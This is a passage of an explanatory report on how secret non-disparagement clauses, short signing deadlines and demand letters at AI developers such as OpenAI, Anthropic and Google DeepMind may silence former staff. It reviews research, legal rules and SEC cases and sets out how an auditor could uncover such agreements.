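The best evidence on warnings comes from a field experiment that randomly assigned noncompete clauses. In *Clause and Effect*, Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026) worked with two investment firms to send about 14,000 real job offers to freelance recruiters. Some contracts had a six-month noncompete on page seven, where the first firm used to put it. Others had it on the first page with a separate signature, and others had no noncompete. Every contract had a confidentiality clause.

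Few people read the hidden version. The median recruiter who opened that contract spent about two seconds on page seven, even though recruiters work with contracts. About a month after the recruiters finished a short task for the first firm, its competitor offered them work. About four weeks later, the first firm sent them a reminder of their obligations, as companies often do with people who have left.

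Before the reminder, Cowgill and colleagues could not detect any effect of the noncompete, even among recruiters who had signed it separately on page one. After the reminder, recruiters whose offer had included the prominent clause were 36% less likely to work for the competitor than those whose offer had no noncompete, and those with the hidden clause were 52% less likely. They estimated that the competitor would have had to pay about $29 an hour more to offset the prominent clause and about $50 more to offset the hidden one, which is more than its average offer.

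None of these recruiters was in any legal danger. The first firm had agreed not to sue or even identify anyone who broke the clause, but the recruiters didn't know that. The results also did not differ meaningfully between states that enforce noncompetes and states that don't.

The reminder may have worked on the people with the hidden clause because it told them the clause existed. But the recruiters who had signed the clause on the first page already knew about it, and they seem to have ignored it until the company wrote to them. An auditor who had read both versions of the contract would have wrongly predicted that the prominent clause would hold people back more and that the email would add little.

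### What people say when the law protects them

Unlike noncompetes and leases, non-disclosure agreements restrict speech. The closest study is *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), which covers broad non-disclosure agreements, including promises not to criticise an employer. California, New Jersey and Illinois passed laws that stopped employers from using these agreements to hide unlawful conduct at work. The researchers compared millions of reviews from before and after the laws on Glassdoor, where staff rate their employers.

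Workers wrote more negative reviews after the laws passed, particularly in industries where such agreements are more common. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) found that the average rating fell by about 6% and mentions of harassment rose by 24%. The section for a company's drawbacks grew about 8% longer, while the section for its good points stayed the same length. Reviewers also became less likely to hide identifying details. A 2022 draft, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, also found a rise in work-related complaints to federal agencies.

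Some of this information also reached the press. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that news coverage of affected companies increased and became more negative after states weakened these agreements. The increase came mainly from companies with large workforces and high media visibility, and from stories about legal issues and corporate social responsibility.

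These studies are weaker evidence about empty threats than the others, because the laws changed what employers could enforce as well as what workers believed. The laws also passed during the #MeToo movement, which encouraged people to report harassment regardless of their contracts. The comparison between industries only partly separates the laws' effect from the movement's.

### Do these findings apply to AI researchers?

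AI researchers may be no harder to fool than the average tenant, even though they are better paid and better educated. In the 2018 version of the noncompete study, the share of people who had turned down an offer partly because of a noncompete was similar at every level of education. About 30% of everyone who had ever signed a noncompete said that one had influenced a decision to stay or leave, compared with 40.7% of those with more than a bachelor's degree.

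The amount of money at stake probably matters more. Hugh, with $2 million at stake, has a much better reason to pay for advice than a tenant with a broken $400 television, and can more easily afford it. But a 5% chance of losing the money is an expected loss of $100,000 for Hugh and only $20 for the tenant. The larger stake makes Hugh more likely to check whether the threat is valid, but also more likely to sign if he runs out of time to check.

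The threat to equity is also stronger than a noncompete in one respect. A worker with a void noncompete can start the new job and wait to see whether the old employer sues. If a company cancels a leaver's units, the leaver has to sue while the company keeps the money. The noncompete studies may therefore understate the effect on people like Hugh.

None of these studies varied how long people had to decide. The claim that a short deadline makes more people sign is an inference from the experiments on information and from common sense about how long it takes to find a lawyer. The direct evidence from AI developers is a few emails from OpenAI. A seven-day deadline seems very likely to produce more signatures than a 21-day one, but nobody has measured how many more.

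### How long should a leaver get?

Some laws provide a benchmark for a fair deadline, though each covers only some departing employees. The most generous in the United States is the Older Workers Benefit Protection Act of 1990, which applies to people aged 40 or over at employers with at least 20 staff. A release of age discrimination claims is valid only if the employee had at least 21 days to consider it, or 45 days if the employer makes the offer to a group, as in a round of layoffs. The employee has seven days after signing to change their mind. The employer must also advise them in writing to consult a lawyer.

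An employee may choose to sign before the 21 days are up, but the employer may not pressure them to by threatening to withdraw the offer early. Neither side can waive the seven days the employee has to change their mind after signing. If the employer breaks these rules, the employee can sue for age discrimination even after signing. The Supreme Court decided in *Oubre v. Entergy Operations* in 1998 that they don't have to give the money back first. The Act does not protect anyone under 40, and it doesn't invalidate the other promises in the agreement, such as a promise not to criticise the company.

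Since 2022, section 12964.5 of California's Government Code has protected departing employees of all ages. An employer that offers a separation agreement must tell the employee that they have a right to consult a lawyer and give them a reasonable time to do so, at least five business days. Here too, the employer may not get an early signature by threatening to withdraw or change the offer. The rule doesn't cover a negotiated settlement of a claim that the employee has already filed.

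OpenAI's seven-day deadline would ordinarily have met the Californian minimum of five business days, since a week without a public holiday contains five. It was a third of the federal minimum for a departing employee aged 40 or over. A lawyer could also argue that a reasonable time is longer than the Californian minimum when the agreement has 25 clauses and puts $2 million at risk.

British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects departing employees more by requiring advice than by requiring time to decide. An employee can sign away statutory claims such as unfair dismissal in a settlement agreement only after taking advice from an independent adviser, usually a solicitor. The adviser must have insurance, and the agreement must identify them. Employers commonly pay towards the fee. Acas, the public body that helps settle employment disputes, recommends in its code of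 practice that employees get at least 10 calendar days to consider the written terms, unless both sides agree otherwise.

If an employer does not allow the 10 days, an employment tribunal can take that into account when it decides whether the employer applied improper pressure, but this alone does not void a British agreement. The adviser requirement applies only to the waiver of statutory claims, so a promise not to criticise the company can bind someone who had no advice if it appears in an ordinary employment contract.

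For an audit, 21 days is the most useful of these figures, even for younger employees. Congress chose it for people deciding whether to give up one kind of legal claim, usually in exchange for severance pay. Someone giving up every claim and agreeing to lifelong silence needs at least as long to think. The time should run from the day the employee received the final text. An auditor would have to establish that date from emails and signing records.

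### The employer's case for short deadlines

Employers have decent reasons for setting deadlines. If an offer stays open indefinitely, a former employee can wait to see whether a legal claim becomes more valuable, while the company can't close the matter or budget for it. Severance is usually optional, so the employer can decide how long to keep the offer open. Many senior employees who leave also have lawyers, and someone with $2 million in equity can usually find one within a week if they treat it as urgent.

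The employer can also defend the warning. If the equity plan really cancels the units of people who don't sign, it would be worse if human resources kept quiet about it. A leaver who lost $2 million because nobody mentioned the condition would have a much stronger complaint than Hugh's.

These arguments work well when the company is offering new money, as in an ordinary severance deal. If Hugh misunderstood the law and let such an offer lapse because he couldn't find a lawyer in time, he would lose at most the severance. With his vested units at stake, he has to be right about both the law and the company's intentions within a week.

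Under US law, an older worker's release of age claims is valid only if the worker gets something of value beyond what they are already entitled to. California's Labor Code also forbids employers from demanding a release before paying wages that are due, though it's less clear whether units in a private holding company count as wages.

The employer's best reply is that the units were never fully earned, because the equity plan always made them conditional on a release. This argument has some force if the company attached the release to the plan and staff could read it before they joined. It is much weaker if the plan mentioned only "a general release" and the promise of silence first appeared in the exit papers. Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity", which is hard to reconcile with a condition that employees discover on their last day.

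The wish to settle matters also doesn't explain why the deadline has to be so short, since a 21-day limit would settle them only two weeks later than a seven-day one. Protecting secrets doesn't explain it either, because the confidentiality agreement already protects them. In the recruiters' experiment, where everyone had signed a confidentiality agreement, about 4% of those who did the first firm's task passed its confidential résumés to the competitor, and adding a noncompete made no detectable difference. A company that wants silence as well as confidentiality can offer to pay for it, with any deadline it likes, without mentioning vested units in the letter.

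## How does a secret agreement stay hidden from colleagues and auditors?

A company that pays a departing employee to keep quiet can also require them to hide the deal. Ruth's employer did this when it made her promise not to reveal that her agreement existed.

Suppose three people ask Ruth about her exit in the month after she leaves. Priya, who still works at the company, asks whether former staff can criticise it. Tom, who is about to resign, asks what to expect. An auditor asks whether the company has restricted what she can say. A truthful answer to any of them would break the agreement, so Ruth says the exit was fine and changes the subject.

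Priya, Tom and the auditor all hear what they would have heard from someone who had signed nothing. Priya assumes that former colleagues who never criticise the company have no complaints. Tom goes to his exit meeting without speaking to a lawyer first, because he doesn't know he'll need one. The auditor notes that a leaver reported no restrictions. If Tom then signs the same agreement, the next person to resign can't learn about it from him either.

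Secrecy also hurts new recruits. They could ask about exit terms before joining, when the company is most eager to please them, but only if they know there is a reason to ask.

### How Anthropic's agreements came to light

In the summer of 2024, a few weeks after the news about OpenAI, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said the company had offered at least one of them a significant financial incentive. He was confident in both claims but couldn't share the private information they were based on. He knew of no case in which Anthropic had withheld vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was similarly bad.

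An Anthropic employee replied that they had read their contract carefully before signing it, and again a few days earlier, and were pretty sure it contained nothing like this. The employee was probably right about the contract, but it was the wrong document to check. As another reader pointed out, OpenAI's clause was in the papers people got when they left, so its current staff would not have signed it or even known about it either.

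A former employee who left Anthropic in June 2023 then wrote that the company had never offered them such an agreement. This is better evidence because it comes from someone who had been through an exit, but it covers only one. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, so someone who resigns may never see the severance papers.

When a secrecy clause covers its own existence, outsiders can learn of it only if a signer breaks the agreement, someone inside the company leaks it, or the company admits it exists. Habryka would not say how many people had signed, or whether his source had broken a contract by telling him, because the answers might identify someone. One reader was reasonably uneasy that the source might have promised secrecy and then anonymously broken that promise.

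In this case Anthropic did own up. Sam McCandlish, one of its cofounders, replied on the forum with four main points:

- Anthropic had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity, so nobody had risked losing units by criticising it.
- It had included standard non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements, and in some employment contracts outside the United States.
- It had decided that this conflicted with its mission, and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.
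- Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the agreement against signers who raised concerns about safety.

McCandlish was posting from a new, unverified account, so another cofounder, Jack Clark, confirmed on Twitter that this was the company's official position.

The first point is the main difference from OpenAI, since an Anthropic leaver who refused to sign would have lost only severance pay.

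McCandlish and Habryka disagreed about whether the secrecy had been ambiguous. McCandlish had written that Anthropic regretted that some previous agreements were "unclear" on whether signers could disclose them. Habryka replied that this seemed to be "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of plainly forbade any mention of the non-disparagement clause. Neel Nanda, a researcher who had signed one, said his agreement was "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms, though he added that McCandlish might not have known about it.

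McCandlish then wrote that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. He said that anyone who had signed one could now talk about it, even if a non-disclosure clause had previously prevented them. Habryka complained that this still wasn't a plain admission.

Nanda had signed the document he described, so at least one agreement was explicit. Others may have been unclear, and McCandlish may have seen only those. Nobody outside the company knows how many there were of either kind, because Anthropic did not publish what share of its departing employees had received the clause. According to unnamed sources, Anthropic also refused at least one employee who pushed back on the clause.

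An auditor who asked only for current templates could have missed the non-disparagement clause. The severance template would have contained it until the end of May 2024 but might not have by July, although people who had signed the old version still had a contract containing it. An auditor therefore needs every version the company used during the audit period, with a list of who signed which.

Anthropic's release also had gaps. It reached only people who read the forum or heard about it from someone who did. The promise not to enforce applied to safety concerns, so Nanda asked whether Anthropic would still enforce the rest of the agreement. The company released him from all of it, but he noted that its position on other signers remained unclear. Anthropic invited signers with concerns to email human resources, which would have revealed to the company who was thinking of speaking.

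### Are these clauses just standard paperwork?

A start-up founder in the same discussion made a good defence of Anthropic. The founder had received two severance templates, one from a leading venture investor and one from a leading law firm. Both had non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses, as did the top three templates in a web search. The reasons were mundane, since dismissals get messy and a company often can't give its side in public without inviting a lawsuit or revealing things about other staff. The founder thought it unfair to read much into the delay, because legal documents take time to change.

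Five templates are too few to show how common the clauses are. But a lawyer quite plausibly put them in Anthropic's first draft and nobody gave them much thought, which would mean the company was careless rather than acting in bad faith.

The ban on revealing that the agreement existed is harder to defend. The law firm's template made the "terms and contents" of the letter confidential, which arguably leaves a leaver free to say that they signed something. Nanda's agreement also made its existence confidential. Without this ban, an employer could still keep the size of a payment secret, but the leaver could say "they paid me not to criticise them", and others would know how to interpret the leaver's silence.

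### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic has since promised not to impose non-disparagement obligations on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. The promise appears in a 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the public document that sets out how it manages the risks of its models. Anthropic also says there that any non-disparagement clause it does offer will not stop the signer from raising such concerns or from disclosing "the existence of that clause".

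Anthropic's policy still allows non-disparagement clauses, as long as they are not secret and make an exception for safety. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited Anthropic with publicly renouncing the clauses in severance agreements. That fairly summarizes what McCandlish had said, but the policy guarantees less. An employee who leaves under one of the permitted clauses would still have to guess whether a complaint about, say, how managers treated a safety team counts as a safety concern.

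The promise is also only about contracts, so an auditor would still have to check what representatives tell leavers.

Anthropic has ways of catching a breach. It commits to commissioning an outside review, roughly once a year, of whether it has followed the policy's main procedural commitments. If the reviewer counts the promise about employee agreements as one of them, the review would be a good opportunity to inspect signed copies. In March 2026 Anthropic also published an updated policy with more channels for reporting breaches. An employee said in 2024 that the link to the outside reporting platform was public, so people could use it after leaving the company.

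The Future of Life Institute noted in November 2025 that nobody had publicly reported a whistleblower or retaliation incident at Anthropic since the institute's previous index that summer. The lack of reports would mean little at a company whose former employees might have signed secret agreements. It is more reassuring if Anthropic keeps its promise and the people who signed the old agreements know they can speak.

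### What silence showed at OpenAI

Outsiders tried to get around the secrecy at OpenAI by asking everyone who could speak to do so. *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI* gives an incomplete list of former staff and estimates that more than 500 people might have signed the exit papers. Five had publicly reported being released from the terms, and seven had reported that they were not subject to them.

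The compilers borrowed the idea from the "warrant canary". American authorities sometimes demand customer data from a company and forbid it to disclose the demand, so some companies posted a statement on their websites that they had never received one, which they could delete if that changed. The version for OpenAI relied on people who were free to talk. If Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them, Alice's silence becomes more conspicuous.

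Silence is more conspicuous when more of the people who are free to speak post a statement. Suppose a company has 1,000 former staff, of whom 200 are still under a secret agreement and never mention it. If 3% of the other 800 post a statement, 976 people stay silent, and 20.5% of them are under an agreement. That is barely higher than the 20% among all former staff, so silence reveals almost nothing. If 80% of the 800 post, only 360 people stay silent, and 56% of them are under an agreement.

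At OpenAI, at most 12 of the 500 or so people (about 2%) had made a statement when the collection appeared. A reader could infer very little from any one person's silence. But Kokotajlo and others reported that they had not signed the agreement, or that OpenAI had never offered it to them, so the company can't have got everyone to sign.

Even former employees whom OpenAI had released from their promise not to criticise it had reasons not to post about the release. One former employee from 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and staff had no equity, received an email that lifted this promise but not the promise to keep the agreement secret. They felt unable to write "OpenAI has released me" without asking human resources, which gave permission. People who left later received a different email, in which OpenAI wrote that it did not intend to enforce the agreement at all.

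Jacob Hilton, another former employee whom OpenAI had released, gave more ordinary reasons for staying quiet. Some people were still deciding what to say, and most didn't want to be part of a public controversy. Many didn't want to criticise their old employer, so the release wasn't a big event for them.

Kelsey Piper, the journalist who broke the OpenAI story, had better evidence than the public list. In a comment on *Non-disparagement canaries for OpenAI*, she wrote that about half a dozen former staff she had spoken to before the releases all later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others had since confirmed the same, and nobody had complained to her of being left out. The list's compilers were partly right to suspect that not everyone had received an email, since people who signed before 2019 did not reliably get one, but those she knew of could get a release by writing to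 human resources.

People who contact a journalist are not a random sample, and someone still under the agreement might have been too cautious to do so. But people could talk to Piper in private, which was not possible with the list, and OpenAI would have taken a large risk by secretly leaving many people out after a public promise. It probably released most people from the agreement.

OpenAI's offer in May 2024 did not cover people with mutual agreements. Piper believed that this group included Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI, and Hilton guessed much the same. It is still unclear whether OpenAI later released these people too. Clark was on the compilers' list of people in influential jobs who had not said whether they were under an agreement. His silence is equally consistent with a mutual agreement that still applies, a release that he didn't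 mention, and never having signed.

The list also included Beth Barnes, then head of research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, who had signed OpenAI's release. Hilton doubted that such agreements much affected people in evaluation or policy, who rarely need to disparage a company in their jobs. He may well be right, but their readers still had no way to take the agreement into account. An auditor should ask its own staff whether any of them has signed a similar agreement with the company under audit, and the company should release them too.

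### The written release for the audit

An auditor has less need to interpret silence if the company formally lets people talk. A written release for the audit is a signed statement by the company that leavers may tell the auditor anything about their departure, including agreements they have promised to keep secret. The experience at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests what it should contain:

- It names the auditor and gives a way to check the caller's identity. Otherwise a cautious leaver may suspect that the company is testing them.
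- It covers the existence and the terms of every agreement, as well as anything the company told the leaver about them. Lifting the promise not to criticise is not enough, as the 2017 employee found.
- It promises no action of any kind. The company will not sue, cancel units, force a sale or shut the leaver out of tender offers. If a separate company holds the equity, as Aestas does at OpenAI, that company must sign too.
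- It reaches every leaver directly, at a private address. The auditor should send it, using payroll records to find the names, since a list of people with separation agreements might leave out the ones that matter.
- It follows the contract's own rules for changes. Barnes pointed out that OpenAI had released her by an informal email, whereas the agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both parties. The company should therefore sign first and leave a line for the leaver.

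A short letter could do most of this. For example, Ruth's former employer could write:

> You may tell Northgate Audit that you signed an agreement with us, what is in it and what we told you about it, even if you promised to keep it secret. Neither we nor the company that holds your equity will sue you, cancel your units or exclude you from a sale for doing so. You don't need to ask us first, and we will not ask Northgate who replied. We enclose a copy of everything our records show you signed.

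The enclosed copies matter because people who leave can be mistaken about what they signed. Hilton thought some former OpenAI staff might never have noticed the non-disparagement clause. Barnes signed the release but was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. Someone like that could tell an auditor in good faith that they had signed only the usual paperwork.

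The company can reasonably keep technical secrets out of the release. A departing employee can disclose a seven-day signing deadline without revealing how the company trains its models.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few narrow categories, including legally privileged material.

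Encouraging current staff to talk is a weaker guarantee than a written release, because it doesn't free a leaver from an old contract. The exception for privileged material could also matter in an audit of exits. A separation agreement is not privileged once the company has sent it to the leaver, but a lawyer's advice on how hard to press people to sign probably is.

### What a release cannot fix

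A release removes a legal risk, but former employees have other reasons for caution. Barnes thought signing the agreement probably affected what she said, mainly because she wanted a reputation for keeping her promises, but she thought other pressures on researchers mattered more. Confidentiality agreements cover most of what they saw inside the company. A developer can also become less keen to collaborate with a critic, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, and it can't credibly promise that every manager will stay friendly. Many researchers also prefer to be neutral experts rather than campaigners.

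A company can waive only its own rights. If it promised the leaver secrecy in a mutual agreement, it would need the leaver's consent before handing over the document. McCandlish made a similar reservation in 2024, when he wrote that Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations under mutual agreements. The auditor can still ask the company how many such agreements exist, and ask it to forward a consent request to each leaver.

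Finally, the company may refuse to sign the release. The auditor should then report the refusal and be careful about what they conclude from the interviews. "No leaver reported a restriction" would be accurate but misleading, because Ruth didn't report one either.

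## Does a clause or a legal letter matter if no lawsuit follows?

Ruth's agreement was secret, but some researchers at Google DeepMind in London can see a lifelong ban on criticising the company in their employment contracts. Google says it does not enforce the ban against people who have left. Staff want it deleted because they think a clause can silence people even if the company never enforces it.

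### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined Google DeepMind in May 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. She resigned on 20 October 2026 over Google's contracts with the Israeli government and the Pentagon. She told colleagues in a letter that she no longer believed the company's technology would have "a net positive impact on society" (quoted in Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

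*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that Liguori criticised Google publicly despite the ban and shared her contract. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but that "being sued by Google is different". IBTimes UK reported that another researcher resigned in October over the company's military work, and that the two departures led UK colleagues to check their own contracts, where they found the same clause.

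The Washington Post covered the dispute on 3 November. According to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), the Post's reporters had read one employment contract and interviewed two current employees, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the two described a staff discussion group on the clause, where dozens of people took part and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One of the two employees said that if the clause can't be enforced, "the reason is to basically intimidate people".

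That week a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. Google also dropped the restriction from new contracts, but existing contracts still contained it on 5 November. By 1 December the company was looking to amend them too, according to Steinhorn, who doesn't name a source at Google for this.

It's unclear how many people have the clause. The London office has about 1,200 staff, and the public evidence is Liguori's contract, the contract the Post read, and the accounts of colleagues who checked theirs. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this one is in the contract people sign when they join, so someone leaving can't avoid it by refusing to sign exit papers. None of these reports links the clause to equity.

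### Is an unenforced clause harmless?

Google can reasonably argue that the clause matters little if no lawsuit follows. Liguori broke the ban very publicly, and Steinhorn's account six weeks later mentions no lawsuit or legal letter. The UK's Employment Rights Act 1996 also limits the clause, because a contract can't stop a worker from making a "protected disclosure", roughly a report in the public interest of a crime, a danger to health and safety or another listed wrong. Amending old contracts takes time, and meanwhile staff have an executive's word.

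Liguori partly agrees that staff overestimate the danger. In Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she distinguished between the boundaries people perceive and "the real boundaries", and urged others to speak.

But her example is weak evidence that the clause is harmless, because people it silenced would not give interviews. The legal protection is also limited. It covers disclosures to journalists only under stricter conditions than disclosures to an employer or a regulator, and it may not cover opinions about military contracts at all.

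How far a departing employee can rely on the executive's word depends on exactly what Google has promised, and the reports differ. International Business Times reports that Google "does not enforce" the restrictions, which is a claim about its practice. Breese reports that it "will not" enforce them, which is a promise. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, the company "doesn't plan to" enforce them, which leaves it free to change its plans. An auditor can check the claim about practice against records, but records can't show what future management will do.

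English law does give such promises some force. If a company clearly promises not to use a contractual right and someone relies on that promise, a court can stop the company from going back on its word if that would be unfair. Lawyers call this promissory estoppel. It may only suspend the right, though, so the company could perhaps revive the ban for future remarks by giving reasonable notice. A leaver would also have to prove what the executive said. A short deed, a formal document that binds the company even if it gets nothing in return, would remove both problems.

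The staff's strongest argument is that Google gains nothing from the clause unless it might use it. If the company would never enforce it against a former employee, deleting it would take only some paperwork. If it is keeping the clause for an extreme case, such as a campaign of malicious lies, departing employees have to guess what would count as extreme, and defamation law already covers malicious lies.

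Even if the clause were deleted, employees who hope to keep their jobs would still have reasons to stay silent. The two employees who spoke to the Post feared retaliation while they still worked at Google, and the executive's assurance covered only people who had left.

### How the SEC treats a threat that nobody carried out

US securities regulators have long held that a company can break the law with a clause it never uses. Rule 21F-17(a), which the SEC adopted under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids anyone to obstruct a person who wants to contact SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation. This includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", so a company can break the rule by sending a threatening letter, even if it never sues.

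The SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024) includes answers from staff in its whistleblower office, who note that these are their own views, not rules. They say a company's action can break the SEC's whistleblower rule even if it stops no one. They add that restrictive wording in a code of conduct or training material can break the rule as well as a contract can, and so can behaviour with no document behind it. The SEC charged one company president who threatened to fire employees for speaking to the agency, and a company co-founder who cut off an employee's access to company computers after the employee raised concerns.

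The staff also think that an agreement may break the rule if one clause lets people report to the SEC and another restricts it. They cite the games company Activision Blizzard, whose separation agreements allowed reports to agencies but required former staff to tell the company if an agency asked them for information. This weakens OpenAI's best defence of its old exit papers, which is that one clause allowed leavers to give information to agencies, because other clauses demanded secrecy and made leavers waive rights to money.

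The first case was against KBR, an engineering contractor in Houston, in April 2015. KBR made witnesses in its internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the interview without the legal department's permission. The SEC didn't know of any employee whom the statement had stopped from reporting, or of any attempt by KBR to enforce it. KBR nevertheless paid $130,000 without admitting or denying the findings. It also agreed to tell the US employees who had signed the statement that they didn't need permission to go to the authorities.

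By early November, Google had corrected the form for new staff and told existing staff that the old wording no longer mattered, but the wording was still in their contracts.

The SEC can bring a case over a contract clause without evidence that the company enforced it. It did so in May 2026 against Foot Locker, whose separation agreements made leavers give up any whistleblower reward. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) finds that about 148 leavers, including senior executives and staff in finance and legal roles, signed such agreements in return for severance pay between July 2020 and June 2024. The SEC was "unaware of any instances" in which Foot Locker had enforced the waiver or a leaver had declined to speak to the agency because of it.

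Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it. But it used several templates for different kinds of departure and updated only some of them, so some departing employees were still signing the waiver until June.

Foot Locker paid $148,000. Debevoise & Plimpton's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) notes that this was $1,000 per agreement and suggests that the SEC might use the same rate again. It also notes that the settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025, and advises companies to check their equity agreements and training materials as well as their separation agreements. J.P. Morgan paid far more, $18 million, in January 2024 over agreements with its clients.

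The cases support the staff's legal position, but they are poor evidence about behaviour. Foot Locker settled without admitting the findings, so no court tested them. The SEC did not claim that the waiver had silenced anyone, but that doesn't show the waiver was harmless, because the SEC has no obvious way to find people who decided not to contact it. Evidence that unenforceable terms change behaviour has to come from studies such as the experiment with the recruiters.

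### Most safety concerns fall outside the rule

Rule 21F-17 would probably not have protected Liguori. It protects communication with the SEC about possible violations of securities law, and she was speaking to journalists about military contracts. It also doesn't let people sue a company that threatens them, because only the SEC can bring a case.

The rule doesn't apply if Ruth tells a podcast host that managers cut short a safety test. But if her employer had told investors that it completed every safety test before releasing a model, that statement might be a securities violation. The company could not then lawfully threaten her for reporting it to the SEC, though it could still threaten her over the podcast.

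Some safety concerns may therefore become securities matters when a developer makes claims to investors. This is more likely now that Anthropic is publicly traded, like Google's parent company, Alphabet. The rule also applies to private companies such as OpenAI. In 2023 the SEC charged Monolith Resources, a privately held company, over its separation agreements.

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, adds some protection. It bars developers from using contracts to stop certain employees from reporting catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety incidents, and it doesn't cover reports to the press. Anyone who wants to warn the public must still rely mostly on the contract and the company's goodwill.

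### What is in a demand letter?

A company that wants to enforce a clause usually starts with a demand letter. A law firm emailed Ruth hers four weeks after her podcast interview. The firm named its client, summarised what she had said, and quoted the non-disparagement clause. It told her to have the episode taken down within five days, to stop making similar statements, and to confirm in writing that she had done both. It also listed what the company might seek in court, including damages and legal fees, and reserved all the company's rights.

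"Reserving rights" means only that the company has not given up any rights by writing instead of suing. Lawyers include the phrase out of habit, but someone who has never had a legal letter can take it to mean that a lawsuit is coming.

Such a letter is cheap to send. If a lawyer spends three hours on it at $900 an hour, the company pays $2,700. Ruth hears from a friend that defending a lawsuit could cost her $300,000, and she puts the chance of one at 3%. Her expected cost of keeping the episode online is 0.03 × $300,000, or $9,000, even if she would win, while removing it costs her no money.

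Sending only a letter also lets the company avoid the risks of suing. If it sued in California, Ruth could ask the judge to throw out early any claim that attacked her speech on a public issue, and if she succeeded, the company would normally have to pay her legal fees. A judge would also read the clause, and journalists could read the complaint. The only copies of a letter may be in Ruth's inbox and the files of the company and its lawyers.

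Many letters are also marked "confidential" or "not for publication", and recipients may think they cannot show them to anyone. The label alone usually does not create a duty to keep the letter secret. The Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, has warned them since 2022 against using these labels without good reason and against exaggerating the consequences for the recipient. Ruth's secrecy clause could be an obstacle, however, because the letter quotes an agreement she has promised not to mention.

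### Letters about files and letters about opinions

Developers often have good reasons to write to former staff. Details of how a company trains a model can be very valuable to its competitors, and a former employee may still have them on a personal laptop. A letter asking for them back is reasonable, and it is usually better for both sides than a lawsuit.

Suppose Hugh, the researcher with $2 million of equity, copied 40 files to a personal drive two days before he left for a competitor. His former employer sends him a letter listing the files and when he copied them. It asks him to return the files, delete any other copies and confirm that he hasn't shared them. The letter doesn't mention his opinions of the company, and the company would have had the same reason to send it if he had never spoken in public.

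Ruth's letter and Hugh's differ in ways that an auditor can check:

| | Hugh's letter, about files | Ruth's letter, about criticism |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Copying shown in computer logs | A podcast interview |
| What it identifies | 40 files, with dates and times | Remarks that "harm the company's reputation" |
| Promise it relies on | Confidentiality agreement | Non-disparagement clause |
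| What it asks for | Return, deletion and confirmation | Removal of the episode and future silence |

Real letters are often harder to classify because a lawyer can describe almost any criticism as a leak. Ruth's remark that managers cut short a test reveals something about the company's internal work, so the letter could have relied on her confidentiality agreement without mentioning disparagement.

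An auditor can then look at how the company treated former employees who revealed similar facts in a flattering way. Perhaps another former researcher described the same testing programme at a conference, in as much detail as Ruth, and praised its thoroughness. If the company wrote only to Ruth, it was probably objecting to her criticism. The comparison is imperfect, since the conference speaker may have asked for permission first.

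An auditor can also check whether the letter tells the leaver what they may still do. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. A company that doesn't mention this protection in its employees' confidentiality agreements can lose the right to recover extra damages and legal fees from those employees. Companies don't have to repeat it in a demand letter, but a letter that includes it is less likely to frighten a leaver out of going to the authorities.

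Legitimate letters are probably becoming more common as lawsuits over trade secrets increase. Filings in US federal courts rose between 2021 and 2024 to more than 1,200 a year, according to the legal data company Lex Machina. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files before taking a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI itself the next month, in a complaint that quotes an obscene reply from a former finance executive whom xAI had confronted about his confidentiality duties. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, also sued a former employee and his new employer that September.

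These disputes are about competition, and none shows a developer trying to silence a safety concern. But they affect critics indirectly, because a departing employee who has read about the lawsuits will take even a vague letter about "confidential information" more seriously.

Public examples of AI developers sending demand letters to former staff over safety criticism are hard to find. That could mean developers rarely send them, or that the letters work, since someone who takes down a post to avoid a lawsuit is unlikely to publish the letter.

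### Enforcement without a lawsuit

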